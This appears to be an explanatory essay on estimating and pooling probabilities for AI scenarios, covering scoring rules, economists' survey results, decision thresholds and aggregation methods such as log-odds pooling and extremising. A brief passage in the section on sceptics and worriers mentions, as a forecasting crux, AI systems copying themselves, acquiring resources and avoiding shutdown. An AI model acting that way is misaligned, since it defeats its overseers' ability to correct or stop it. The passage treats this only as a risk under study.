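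This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. Of the countries in the study, only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that the specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had also acquired nuclear weapons, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. Forecasters also had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. The study therefore can't show whether anyone can tell a 1% risk from a 4% risk.

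Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing subjects with known warning signs. They required that between 5% and 25% of cases change over 25 years, so that the questions were neither trivial nor hopeless. Some parts of an AI scenario fit this description, such as which countries will have nuclear weapons in 2045, but the arrival of AGI does not, because there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency.

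Long-range forecasts can also go wrong because people tend to underestimate how quickly risk accumulates, an error anyone can check for immediately. If an event has an independent 1% chance of happening each year, the chance of it happening at least once in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Somebody who gives 10% for the next five years and 15% for the next 25 must expect the risk to fall sharply after the first five, since a constant annual risk would give about 41% over 25 years.

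### Why scores can't reveal exaggerated tiny risks

A forecaster can have an excellent record and still greatly exaggerate very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million.

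The logarithmic score penalizes a forecaster by −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. F and G differ on only 1% of questions, and on those G's expected penalty is at most about 0.01 higher. The average gap over all questions is therefore at most about 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

Luck affects the scores far more. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so the average over N questions has a standard deviation of √(0.1/N). With 100 million questions, the standard deviation is about 0.00003, a third of the gap, so F will nearly always score better. The Brier score squares the small differences, which shrinks the gap to about 0.000001 and raises the number of questions needed to around a trillion.

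These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. A more exact calculation for the logarithmic score gives a gap of about 0.000025 and a variance of 0.25, so F would need about two billion questions for a 95% chance of outscoring G. This number depends heavily on F and G answering different questions. If they answered the same ones, luck would affect both alike on 99% of them, and about 100,000 questions would be enough. If every question also had a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough.

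Nobody has even a thousand questions comparable to human extinction with known outcomes, so Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion holds on either assumption. If one person puts the risk from AI at 1% and another puts it at one in a million, the first person's better record of forecasting elections and benchmark results is no reason to prefer the 1% estimate.

The logarithmic score penalises the opposite mistake much more heavily, since a forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens receives an infinite penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor think this leads unsure forecasters to choose the high end of their range. A forecaster who thought the true risk was equally likely to be 1% or 0.01% would minimise the expected penalty by stating the average, 0.505%. That is the correct probability given what the forecaster knows, though it is about fifty times the lower figure and about half the higher one.

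Scenarios with a probability near 20% don't have this problem. If one forecaster says 40% whenever the true probability is 20%, an accurate forecaster would have a 95% chance of getting the better logarithmic score after about 50 independent questions if both answered the same ones, or about 110 each if they answered different ones. An analyst who gives 20% to an AI scenario for 2045 could in principle build such a record, but only by making dozens of forecasts about similarly distant and unfamiliar events and waiting about twenty years for the results.

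## What use is a scenario probability that is not a forecast?

Even without a track record, a scenario probability can help people find out what they disagree about, and it is sometimes good enough to base a decision on.

### Karger's case for a reference set

Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, argues that policy debates already depend on unstated probabilities. People at congressional hearings on AI, for example, assume the risks are big enough to matter but rarely say how big. In *#200* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Karger proposes a "reference set of probabilities" as a remedy. A report of what experts and accurate forecasters believe would let readers say whether they are more or less worried and what they think the report missed, even if the experts and forecasters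 are all wrong.

Karger compares this with the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has asked about inflation, growth and unemployment since the 1960s. The comparison is a good argument for tracking beliefs over time. But economists soon find out how accurate their inflation forecasts were, and no similar feedback will correct a poor estimate for 2100. A reference set for AI therefore has to be judged by whether it improves the discussion.

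Two projects that Karger worked on give some idea of whether using numbers helps a debate. Neither compared a debate that used numbers with one that didn't, so they can't show that a debate in words alone would have gone worse.

### What economists expect from AI

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) built a reference set for the American economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average.

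Participants gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, using scenarios like LEAP's. They then forecast economic growth and other figures, first without assuming anything about AI and then assuming each scenario in turn. When someone's answers contradicted one another, the researchers asked them to reconsider.

The table shows the economists' answers. Growth is the annual average over the five years to 2030, and participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

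| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Middle half of economists' probabilities | 16.8–60% | 31.5–64.5% | 6.7–20% |
| Median forecast of growth | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Middle half of growth forecasts | 1.5–2.2% | 2.2–3.0% | 2.9–4.5% |
| Median forecast of participation in 2050 | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% |

The economists put the chance of moderate or rapid progress at 61.4%. The other groups put it between 55% and 62%, and every group considered rapid progress the least likely scenario.

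With no assumption about AI, the median economist expected growth of 2.5% a year, barely above the recent 2.4%. This is consistent with the 61.4%, because weighting the table's three growth forecasts by their probabilities also gives about 2.5%. The economists expected even rapid progress to add only around a percentage point, because they thought firms would adopt AI slowly, the population would age, and energy and chips would run short.

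A reader who finds 2.5% too low can now work out which number to dispute. Raising the chance of rapid progress from 14% to 50%, and reducing the other two probabilities in proportion, increases expected growth only to 2.8%. Keeping the 14% but assuming that rapid progress would bring 10% growth increases it to 3.4%. Anyone who wants to change these economists' minds about growth would therefore do better to focus on what advanced AI would do to the economy than on how soon it will arrive.

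Scenario probabilities can also go out of date sooner than forecasts that assume a given scenario. In February 2026 the institute put some of the same questions to LEAP, whose median economist gave rapid progress a 20% probability, compared with 10% for the median economist in the main study. Their median growth forecasts under rapid progress were close, at 3.0% and 3.3%. The samples differed, so this doesn't prove that opinion had shifted. But after the progress of the past ten months, the 14% is probably the figure in the table that most needs updating, and an analyst can replace it and keep the rest.

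### How much of the disagreement is about AI?

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mostly disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this claim with the law of total variance.

Variance measures how spread out values are by averaging their squared distances from the mean. When the values fall into groups, the total variance equals the average variance inside the groups plus the variance of the groups' means.

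Suppose someone gives slow and fast AI progress a 50% chance each. They think growth is equally likely to be 1% or 3% if progress is slow, and 3% or 5% if it is fast. The four equally likely values are 1, 3, 3 and 5, with a mean of 3 and a variance of 2. Within each scenario, both values are one point from the scenario's mean, so the variance is 1. The scenario means are 2 and 4, which also have a variance of 1. Half of this person's uncertainty about growth therefore comes from not knowing which scenario will happen.

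If the chance of fast progress fell to 10%, the variance between scenarios would be 0.1 × 0.9 × 2² = 0.36, or 26% of the new total of 1.36. An unlikely scenario adds little to the variance unless its outcome differs greatly from the others.

Karger and colleagues also separated each economist's own uncertainty from the disagreement between economists. For growth to 2030, the variance splits into four parts:

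| | One economist's uncertainty | Disagreement between economists |
|---|---|---|
| Within a scenario | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Between scenarios | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Most of the variance comes from individual economists being unsure what growth would be even if they knew how far AI had advanced. The disagreement between economists is almost entirely about growth within a given scenario, which contradicts Cunningham.

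These results are easy to misreport. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) repeated a summary that attributed the whole 5.2% between scenarios to disagreement about AI capabilities. Only 0.3% reflects disagreement, and the other 4.9% reflects each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen.

Disagreement matters much more for some outcomes, such as labour force participation in 2050, where it accounts for about 40% of the variance in forecasts. Nearly all of this disagreement is again within scenarios, so two economists can agree completely about AI progress and still expect very different participation rates.

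### Would other scenarios give another answer?

The calculation merges slow and moderate progress into one scenario because participants gave full ranges only for rapid progress and for growth overall. Disagreement about whether progress will be slow or moderate therefore counts as disagreement within a scenario, even though it is about AI.

The table of economists' answers suggests that this doesn't change the conclusion. If one economist gives slow progress 17% and another gives it 60%, and they otherwise differ only on moderate progress, their expected growth differs by 0.43 × 0.6, or about 0.26 percentage points, provided both accept the median growth forecasts. Within each scenario, the middle half of growth forecasts covers at least 0.7 points. Treating the three scenarios separately would raise the share of variance between them from about 5% to perhaps 8 or 9%.

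The choice of extreme scenario matters far more. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes three scenarios. In the most extreme, the American economy is growing by 15% a year in 2030, and output is 32% higher than it would be without AI. If growth without AI would be 2% a year, this implies average growth of roughly 8% a year over five years.

Korinek and colleagues give their scenarios no probabilities. Suppose a panel gave a 5% chance to a future with 8% growth, expected 2.5% on average otherwise, and was as uncertain within each scenario as the economists in the study were. The variance between scenarios would be 0.05 × 0.95 × 5.5², or about 1.4, compared with 2.1 within them, so 40% of the total variance would be between scenarios. Even under rapid progress, the median economist in the study gave only a 10% chance to growth above 5.5%.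 The 5.2% therefore reflects this group's beliefs, and a group that took explosive growth seriously could produce a very different figure.

Scenarios can also differ in what they include. Karger and colleagues defined theirs by what AI can do, so any disagreement about adoption is about what happens within a scenario. Korinek and colleagues also specify how widely people use AI, so much of that disagreement would instead be about how likely each scenario is.

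Participants may also have imagined different things under the same label. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two people who both assumed rapid progress could have pictured different abilities. They expect the effect to be small because the written explanations were similar, which is more convincing for 2030 than for 2050. In *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), a superforecaster who took part argues that the scenarios stop in 2030, so participants had to guess what AI would do afterwards. This forecaster expected machines to replace most human labour during the 2030s after either moderate or rapid progress, and predicted median growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050. For somebody with that view, the choice between the two scenarios makes little difference to what they expect for 2050, and the real disagreement about AI is over years that the scenarios don't describe.

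Bayesian Investor also notes that only 30 of the more than 2,000 AI industry staff on the list took part, and suspects that those who expected the greatest effects were too busy. If so, Cunningham could be right about the wider argument between AI companies and economists, even though he is wrong about the economists.

### Sceptics and worriers

Probabilities are harder to use to structure a debate when people disagree by a factor of more than a hundred. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an attempt from April and May 2023. Over eight weeks, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, read about and discussed how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

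The median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among worried participants. The discussion explained little of even that small drop, because half of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention AI risk had received since the release of GPT-4.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers will be known by 2030 and would change their minds. Stated probabilities make it possible to rank cruxes by how much the answer would change someone's estimate and how unsure that person is of the answer.

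The best shared crux was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that a "yes" would have raised the sceptics' estimate from 0.1% to 1%. But the sceptics gave a "yes" only about a 1% chance, so they expected to learn almost nothing from the answer. A "no" would have made the other side less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, on average, the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from opposite sides by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

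Otherwise, the two sides mostly wanted different evidence. The worried participants' best cruxes were mostly about research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI capability were weak cruxes, so a surprising benchmark result or growth figure is unlikely to settle the argument about catastrophe.

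The two sides unexpectedly agreed on some points. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of severe harm from AI (including outcomes less drastic than extinction) within the next thousand years, and the worried side gave 40%. Someone who knew the sceptics only by that name could easily have assumed they thought AI was safe. Much of the dispute was about timing, since the median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median worried participant expected this in 2045.

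The project identified where participants disagreed but did little to reduce the disagreement, which seems to be typical. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) covers 29 scholars from 13 projects in which opponents did research together, and finds that they usually gained a deeper understanding but had no clear winner. It includes only people who finished their projects, so it may be too favourable. Karger thinks the participants in the AI project understood one another well by the end, and sees no evidence that another 900 hours would have brought agreement.

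They may not have needed to agree on the probability. Some of the sceptics considered even a 1% risk high, and one argued for the same policies whether the chance of most of humanity dying was 1% or 25%.

### When a rough probability is good enough

Two different probabilities can justify the same policy, depending on what the policy costs and achieves. Suppose a policy costs C and, if a harmful scenario occurs, prevents a share e of the loss L. If the scenario has probability p, the policy's expected benefit is p × e × L, which exceeds its cost when p is greater than C/(e × L).

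For a measure that costs £1 billion and prevents a fifth of a £50 billion loss, the threshold is 1/(0.2 × 50), or 10%. Someone who gives the scenario 14% and someone who gives it 40% should both support the measure, so they don't need to agree on the probability. If the measure prevented half of the loss, the threshold would be 4%, and an estimate of 14% could be three times too high without changing the decision.

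A probability that nobody claims is calibrated is most useful when compared with the threshold at which a decision would change. The probability only has to be on the right side of that threshold, and the distance between them shows how large an error the decision can tolerate. It therefore makes sense to calculate the threshold before spending weeks refining the probability.

The same calculation shows when the two sides of the 2023 project should agree. Given their probabilities of 0.12% and 20%, both should support a measure if its benefit in a catastrophe is more than about 830 times its cost, and neither should support it if the benefit is less than five times the cost. Since the loss would be enormous, many cheap precautions might meet the higher threshold. But nobody knows what share of the risk a given precaution would remove, so e may be as hard to estimate as p.

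Uncertainty about e can matter more than uncertainty about p even in ordinary cases. If the £1 billion measure might prevent anywhere from 10% to 40% of the loss, the threshold could be anywhere from 20% down to 5%. A planner would then learn more from a trial of the measure than from another survey about AI.

The formula also assumes that the measure is useless in every other scenario and that only average results matter. The threshold is lower if the measure also helps in other scenarios or protects against a loss the planner couldn't survive.

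### When the sources fall on both sides

Suppose the £50 billion loss would occur only if AI progress is rapid. The 10% threshold then equals the economists' median answer. Their average is 14%, and a quarter of them gave 6.7% or less.

A planner can first work out what a mistake would cost. One source might give a probability of 5% and another 20%. If the first is right, adopting the measure loses £0.5 billion on average. If the second is right, rejecting it forgoes £1 billion on average. A planner with no reason to prefer either source can therefore limit the cost of the worst mistake by adopting the measure. If the sources gave 9% and 11%, either mistake would cost only £0.1 billion on average, and the choice would hardly matter.

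The planner may be able to change the measure so that both sources' probabilities justify it. For example, the planner could spend £0.1 billion on preparations now and the other £0.9 billion only if a warning sign appears. Suppose the sign always appears before the harmful scenario and gives a false alarm in 20% of other futures. The expected cost is then £(0.28 + 0.72p) billion, where p is the probability of the harmful scenario. The threshold falls from 10% to 3%, so probabilities of 5% and 20% both justify preparing. But a later response may work less well. If waiting halves the benefit, the threshold is 6.5% and only the 20% probability justifies preparing.

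Planners can also look for a robust choice, one that does reasonably well in every scenario they take seriously. Support for retraining displaced workers may be one example. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the 2026 study, reports that economists expected retraining support to raise labour force participation in 2030 by one percentage point under rapid progress and by half a point with no assumption about AI. They also expected small gains in growth in both cases, and 72% supported the policy. A government could adopt it without deciding whether rapid progress has a 10% or a 20% chance.

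However, a robust choice may be too small for the worst scenario, and several economists doubted that such programmes could keep up with rapid automation. Robustness also depends on which results people care about. Economists expected a job guarantee to raise participation more than any other policy in the survey, yet only 14% supported it.

Sometimes the sources disagree because nobody knows enough. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* gives the example of a six-sided die. You have seen a star on one side, and three sides you haven't seen may also have stars, so the chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. If a bet is worthwhile when the chance is above 10%, you can take it without knowing more. If it is worthwhile only above 50%, you should try to look at the hidden sides first.

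The planner can estimate how much such research is worth. If the 5% and 20% estimates are equally credible, the average is 12.5%, and adopting the £1 billion measure gains £0.25 billion on average. If research could first show which source was right, the planner would adopt the measure only in the 20% case, and the average gain would be £0.5 billion. The research would therefore be worth up to £0.25 billion, provided it was finished in time to act.

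## How can several people's probabilities be pooled?

Pooling means combining several people's probabilities into one by a rule. Averaging is one such rule, and it turns estimates of 5% and 20% into 12.5%. Another common rule gives 10.3%. The results differ much more when the estimates are far apart, as they often are for AI risk.

### One in a thousand and one in four

The simplest rule is the arithmetic mean, also called the linear pool. For n people it is (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)/n.

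The geometric mean of odds, or logarithmic pool, turns each of the n people's probabilities, p, into odds, p/(1 − p). It then multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root, and turns the result, o, back into a probability, o/(1 + o). Averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting the average back into a probability gives the same answer.

The sceptics and the worried participants in the 2023 project on AI catastrophe started with median estimates of 0.1% and 25%. Their linear pool is 12.6%. The odds are about 0.001 and 0.333, and the square root of their product is 0.018, so the logarithmic pool is about 1.8%. The choice of rule makes a sevenfold difference. If the lower estimate had been 0.01%, the linear pool would still be 12.5%, but the logarithmic pool would fall to 0.6%.

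The better rule depends on where the numbers came from. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes a case that suits the linear pool. Two experts give probabilities of 0.1% and 25%. One has taken all the available information into account, the other's number adds nothing, and you can't tell which expert is which. Each number is then equally likely to be the right one, so the probability to use for a bet is their average, 12.6%.

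The logarithmic pool is better when extreme estimates tend to come from people who know more. A commenter on the post simulated experts who watched the same events but stopped at different times. Those who watched longest knew everything the others knew and usually gave the most extreme probabilities. Averaging the experts' log odds was more accurate than averaging their probabilities.

*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) also connects the two pools to the two scoring rules described earlier. Suppose a forecaster has the estimates of 0.1% and 25% and could copy one at random. Reporting the linear pool instead lowers the expected Brier penalty by about 0.016 whether or not the event happens, and no other answer guarantees as large an improvement. The logarithmic pool likewise gives the largest guaranteed improvement under the logarithmic score, so people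 who care about the difference between 0.1% and 0.01% have some reason to prefer that pool.

However, careless answers near zero can ruin a logarithmic pool. If one person writes 0% and nobody writes 100%, the pool is 0% whatever the others answer. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay based on a survey of 42 people interested in the subject, avoids this by changing answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99%.

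The essay also shows how much a pooling rule can affect the headline figure. Respondents gave probabilities for six steps that would together lead to a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, and multiplying the average answers gives 18.7%. The essay then reports a geometric mean of 1.6% for 5,000 artificial forecasts, each made by choosing one respondent's answer at random for each step. Because the choices were independent, the arithmetic mean of these forecasts should be close to 18.7%. Nearly all of the drop therefore comes from using a geometric mean instead of an arithmetic one, and a reader who thinks each artificial forecast is equally likely to be right should use the higher figure.

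A third rule, the median, takes the middle estimate, or the average of the middle two. A careless 0% hardly affects it, but it is unstable when people fall into two camps. If 12 people say 0.1% and 11 say 25%, the median is 0.1%. If two more people say 25%, the median jumps to 25%.

### Pooling three scenarios

For more than two outcomes, the logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean of the probabilities for each scenario and scales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose A gives slow, moderate and rapid AI progress probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and B gives them 20%, 40% and 40%. The geometric means are √(0.6 × 0.2) = 0.346 for slow, √(0.3 × 0.4) = 0.346 for moderate and √(0.1 × 0.4) = 0.2 for rapid. Dividing each by their sum, 0.893, gives about 39%, 39% and 22%.

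| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| B | 20% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| C | 30% | 60% | 10% | 100% |
| Linear pool of A and B | 40% | 35% | 25% | 100% |
| Logarithmic pool of A and B | 39% | 39% | 22% | 100% |
| Medians of A, B and C | 30% | 40% | 10% | 80% |

The two pools are close here because none of the probabilities is extreme. The medians add up to only 80% because each one comes from a different person or pair of people. The median for rapid progress also doesn't reflect how strongly B disagrees with the others, and it would stay the same if B raised 40% to 90%. An analyst can scale the medians up to 37.5%, 50% and 12.5% so that they add up to 100%, but this gives rapid progress 12.5%, compared with 20% in the linear pool.

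Taking the geometric mean of odds separately for each scenario causes a similar problem. For A and B it gives 38%, 35% and 21%, a total of 94%, so the scaling step is necessary.

### What each rule preserves

The linear pool gives "slow or moderate" the same probability whether the two scenarios are merged before or after pooling. A and B give it 90% and 60%, which average 75%, and the pooled probabilities of the separate scenarios, 40% and 35%, also add up to 75%. The logarithmic pool doesn't have this property. If A and B merge the two scenarios before pooling, the pooled probability of rapid progress falls from 22.4% to 21.4%.

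Elkin and Pettigrew give an odder example in *Opinion Pooling*. Two forecasters both think there is a 50% chance of no rain, but one thinks heavy rain is twice as likely as light rain and the other thinks it is half as likely. With three categories, the logarithmic pool raises the chance of no rain from 50% to about 51.5%. An analyst who splits one scenario into variants can therefore change the pooled probability of a different scenario.

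Another advantage of the logarithmic pool is that it gives the same answer whether people update before or after pooling. Suppose A and B learn of an AI result that both consider four times as likely under rapid progress as under either other scenario. A's probability of rapid progress rises from 10% to 31%, and B's from 40% to 73%. The logarithmic pool gives rapid progress 54% in either order, while the linear pool gives 52% if they update first and 57% if they pool first.

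Elkin and Pettigrew doubt that this is a serious fault in the linear pool. Before the news, B considered the result more likely than A did, by a ratio of 2.2 to 1.3. B therefore turned out to be the better forecaster and deserves more weight. If the analyst uses that ratio to change the weights from 50/50 to 63/37 in B's favour, the linear pool of A's and B's new opinions is also 57%.

With fixed weights, no pooling rule can both keep sums consistent and give the same answer whether new evidence is applied before or after pooling, unless it copies one person's opinions. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) cites several statisticians who reply that a pool isn't anybody's belief, so it needn't behave like one. For a published set of scenarios, consistent sums are probably more useful, because readers will combine the categories themselves.

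### When the group should be more confident than its members

Sometimes no average of people's probabilities is right. In an example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a coin's chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Two experts each see one flip land heads, and both put the chance of heads on the next flip at 2/3. The pooled answer should be 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but 3/4 if they saw different flips, because then there have been two heads.

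Extremising tries to correct for this by moving a pooled probability away from 50%. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, use the formula

t(p) = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

which multiplies the log odds by a. With a = 2.5, a pooled probability of 70% becomes 89%.

One of their two reasons is that people keep their estimates closer to 50% to allow for information they don't have. If several people say 60% for different reasons, somebody who knew all the reasons could be much more confident. The other is that random errors near the ends of the scale pull the mean towards 50%. If the right answer is 99%, an error can raise someone's estimate by at most one percentage point but can lower it by far more. This second effect changes the mean but not the median, so the median should need less correction.

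Baron and colleagues tested this on 80 yes-or-no questions about international events, from a tournament with almost 2,000 forecasters. They grouped the forecasters on each question by self-rated expertise and found the value of a that gave the lowest average Brier score.

| Group and rule | Best value of a | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| More expert, mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
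| More expert, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert, mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The medians did need less correction, and before extremising they were also more accurate than the means. But Baron and colleagues chose each value of *a* using the same questions they scored, so these are the largest gains the formula could have produced. They have also found cases where the best value was below 1, presumably because the forecasts were already too extreme.

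Extremising AI scenario probabilities is riskier because nobody knows which way to move them. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) describes a place where it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%. The forecasters evidently have reasons to expect rain, so the pooled probability should be higher than 30%, but the formula with a = 2.5 lowers it to 11% because it pushes forecasts away from 50%. Doubling the average forecast's distance from 20% instead, measured in log odds, gives 42%.

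The same formula would cut the economists' average of 14% for rapid AI progress to about 1%. If they had all started at 5% and each found separate evidence for such progress, the pooled probability should be above 14%. But with no past cases to go on, an analyst would have to invent the starting probability.

### Weighting by past performance

An analyst can also give some people more weight than others. The weighted linear pool is w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ, where the weights add up to 1.

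The best-known way to choose the weights is Cooke's method, also called the Classical Model. Experts first answer "seed" questions from their field, usually by giving a range and a central estimate for each quantity. The analyst already knows the true values or will soon learn them. Hanea and Nane explain in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* that the method scores each expert on calibration and information. Experts score well on calibration if the true values fall inside and outside their ranges about as often as they should, and well on information if their ranges are narrow. Each expert's weight is the product of the two scores, though it can be set to zero if their calibration is very poor.

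For example, an expert who scores 0.4 for calibration and 1 for narrow ranges would get ten times the weight of one who scores 0.02 and 2, because the second expert's poor calibration outweighs their narrower ranges. If the first expert gave an event a probability of 0.1% and the second gave it 25%, the weighted pool would be 2.4%, compared with a simple average of 12.6%. If they swapped answers, the weighted pool would be 22.7%.

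Experts differ a lot in how well they judge their own uncertainty. Colson and Cooke, in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, report that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 professional studies were statistically accurate. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, they found that weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in all but one of those studies. However, they calculated and tested the weights on the same questions, and studies can rarely test them on separate ones.

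Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) compared the errors of single-number predictions from several pooling methods with those from a simple average of the experts' central estimates. Combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights and taking the median reduced the error by 29%, and doing the same with performance weights reduced it by 58%. Using the experts' ranges as well as their central estimates, which requires no seed questions, therefore accounted for half of the 58% reduction.

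This evidence comes from estimates of quantities such as prices or doses, and may not apply to the probabilities of events. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, point out that measuring experts' performance reliably takes many more seed questions when they give probabilities than when they estimate quantities. We can learn almost nothing about an expert's performance from a single probability such as 20%, whereas a single range can be enough to show overconfidence.

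Finding suitable seed questions is even harder for AI scenarios. Weighting people by how well they predicted recent benchmark results would be reasonable for a scenario about 2028. It would be much harder to justify for catastrophe by 2100, because accuracy on short-run questions in the 2022 tournament was almost unrelated to how much long-run danger people saw.

### Which rules have forecast best?

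Rules based on log odds have a good record on short-run political questions. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested one such rule on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people, and it beat several common rules. *Average probabilities, not log odds* favors the simple average, mainly for its consistency, but commenters on the post say that medians and log-odds averages also beat simple averages on Metaculus.

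Hanea and colleagues tried a wider range of methods on three sets of forecasts, including one about whether published findings in social science would replicate. Most performed about equally well, and most did better than the simple mean or median. Many of the methods gave more weight to people who showed signs of good judgement, such as good reasoning or a willingness to change their minds.

These tests show that the simple mean is often too cautious for questions that resolve soon, when many people hold different information. They provide little evidence on whether 12.6% or 1.8% is the better probability for an event in 2100. The rules differ most for very small probabilities, and nobody has scored enough forecasts of rare, distant events to compare the rules there.

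### Why a thousand people may be worth only three

Adding people improves a pool only if their errors differ. Suppose there are n people, each person's error has variance σ², and any two people's errors have correlation r. The variance of their average error is then σ²(r + (1 − r)/n).

A group of 1,000 people reduces the variance by a factor of 1,000 if r is 0. If r is 0.3, the same group reduces it only as much as 3.3 independent people would, and a group of ten reduces it as much as 2.7 would. No group, however large, can reduce the variance more than 1/r independent people would.

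People who forecast AI may make similar errors because they read the same benchmark results and often the same few published estimates, and some of them know one another. Baron and colleagues expect extremising to help less when forecasters' judgements are correlated, so an analyst should be especially cautious about extremising forecasts from people who have discussed the question together.

Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that everybody shares, such as one caused by a survey question's wording. Extremising could make it worse, because it treats agreement as if each person had separate evidence. Asking ten people who use different methods is therefore often more useful than asking another thousand who were trained in the same field and read the same papers.

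### When to leave the numbers apart

An analyst shouldn't pool answers to different questions. A probability of human extinction and a probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment have no meaningful average, and neither do predicted arrival dates for AGI that rely on different definitions of it.

Even when everybody has answered the same question, a pool can hide a split between two groups. The sceptics and the worried participants in the 2023 project finished with medians of 0.12% and 20%. The linear pool of these medians is 10.1% and the logarithmic pool is 1.7%, and neither represents the typical view in either group. Pooling makes more sense when most people's answers are near the middle, because their differences are then more likely to be errors that cancel out.

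One alternative is to report a range. Elkin and Pettigrew describe a method in which a group whose members give 20% and 40% reports every probability from 20% to 40%. The group would then pay at most 20p for a bet that returns £1 if the event happens, and would sell that bet for no less than 40p, so no member would think it had overpaid or sold too cheaply. But if somebody offers the bet at 30p, the range doesn't tell the group whether to buy it. (Dempster's and Yager's rules are other ways of combining opinions without reducing them to a single probability.)

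A range from 0.12% to 20% also doesn't show whether people are spread across it or clustered at the two ends. Reporting each group's median, its size and how its members were chosen is more informative. Suppose a precaution is worth taking whenever the risk is above 1%. Both pooled probabilities are above that threshold, but the typical sceptic's is below it. Showing the groups separately lets readers see that adopting the precaution means siding against the sceptics.

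## How can an analyst combine surveys, platforms and judgement into scenario probabilities?

An analyst can start from the survey whose question most closely matches the scenario, then adjust the result for evidence that has appeared since. This is slower than averaging every available number, but it avoids mixing answers to different questions. Grace and colleagues call expert predictions one piece of the puzzle, alongside methods such as extrapolating trends, studying similar past events and applying economic models. Few of these methods produce a probability for a particular scenario, so the analyst has to judge how each one should change the estimate.

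The example in this section estimates the probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI capability by the end of 2030. The survey figures are real, but the analyst's judgements are invented for illustration, and readers should replace them with their own.

### Fix the question

The scenarios come from the 2026 survey of economists. In the slow one, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day, and people still make nearly all scientific breakthroughs. In the moderate one, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days. In the rapid one, no freelance software engineer can outperform AI, a single AI agent can write a prize-winning novel and negotiate the film contract, and robots can fix the plumbing in any home. An ability counts only if AI is as reliable at it as a professional and the computing costs no more than a professional's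 pay for the same time.

A world with excellent software but clumsy robots fits none of these descriptions. Karger and colleagues therefore asked which scenario a panel of experts would most often choose as the best match at the end of 2030. Apart from ties, this assigns every future to exactly one scenario. The panel would presumably choose the slow scenario if progress stalls, and the rapid one if AI goes far beyond the rapid description.

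The disadvantage is that the answer depends partly on how the panel weighs robots against novels. An analyst who cares only about office work could leave the robots out, but the economists' percentages would no longer apply to the analyst's question.

### List what each source asked

The next step is to write down what each source asked, whom it asked and when. Two entries in the table need explanation. In the pilot study described by METR (2025), experts gave a 20% chance of much faster AI progress, defined as growth in "effective compute" becoming three times as fast by 2029. Effective compute combines computing power with how efficiently developers use it. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a company would prefer AI researchers with no humans to the best human researchers with no AI.

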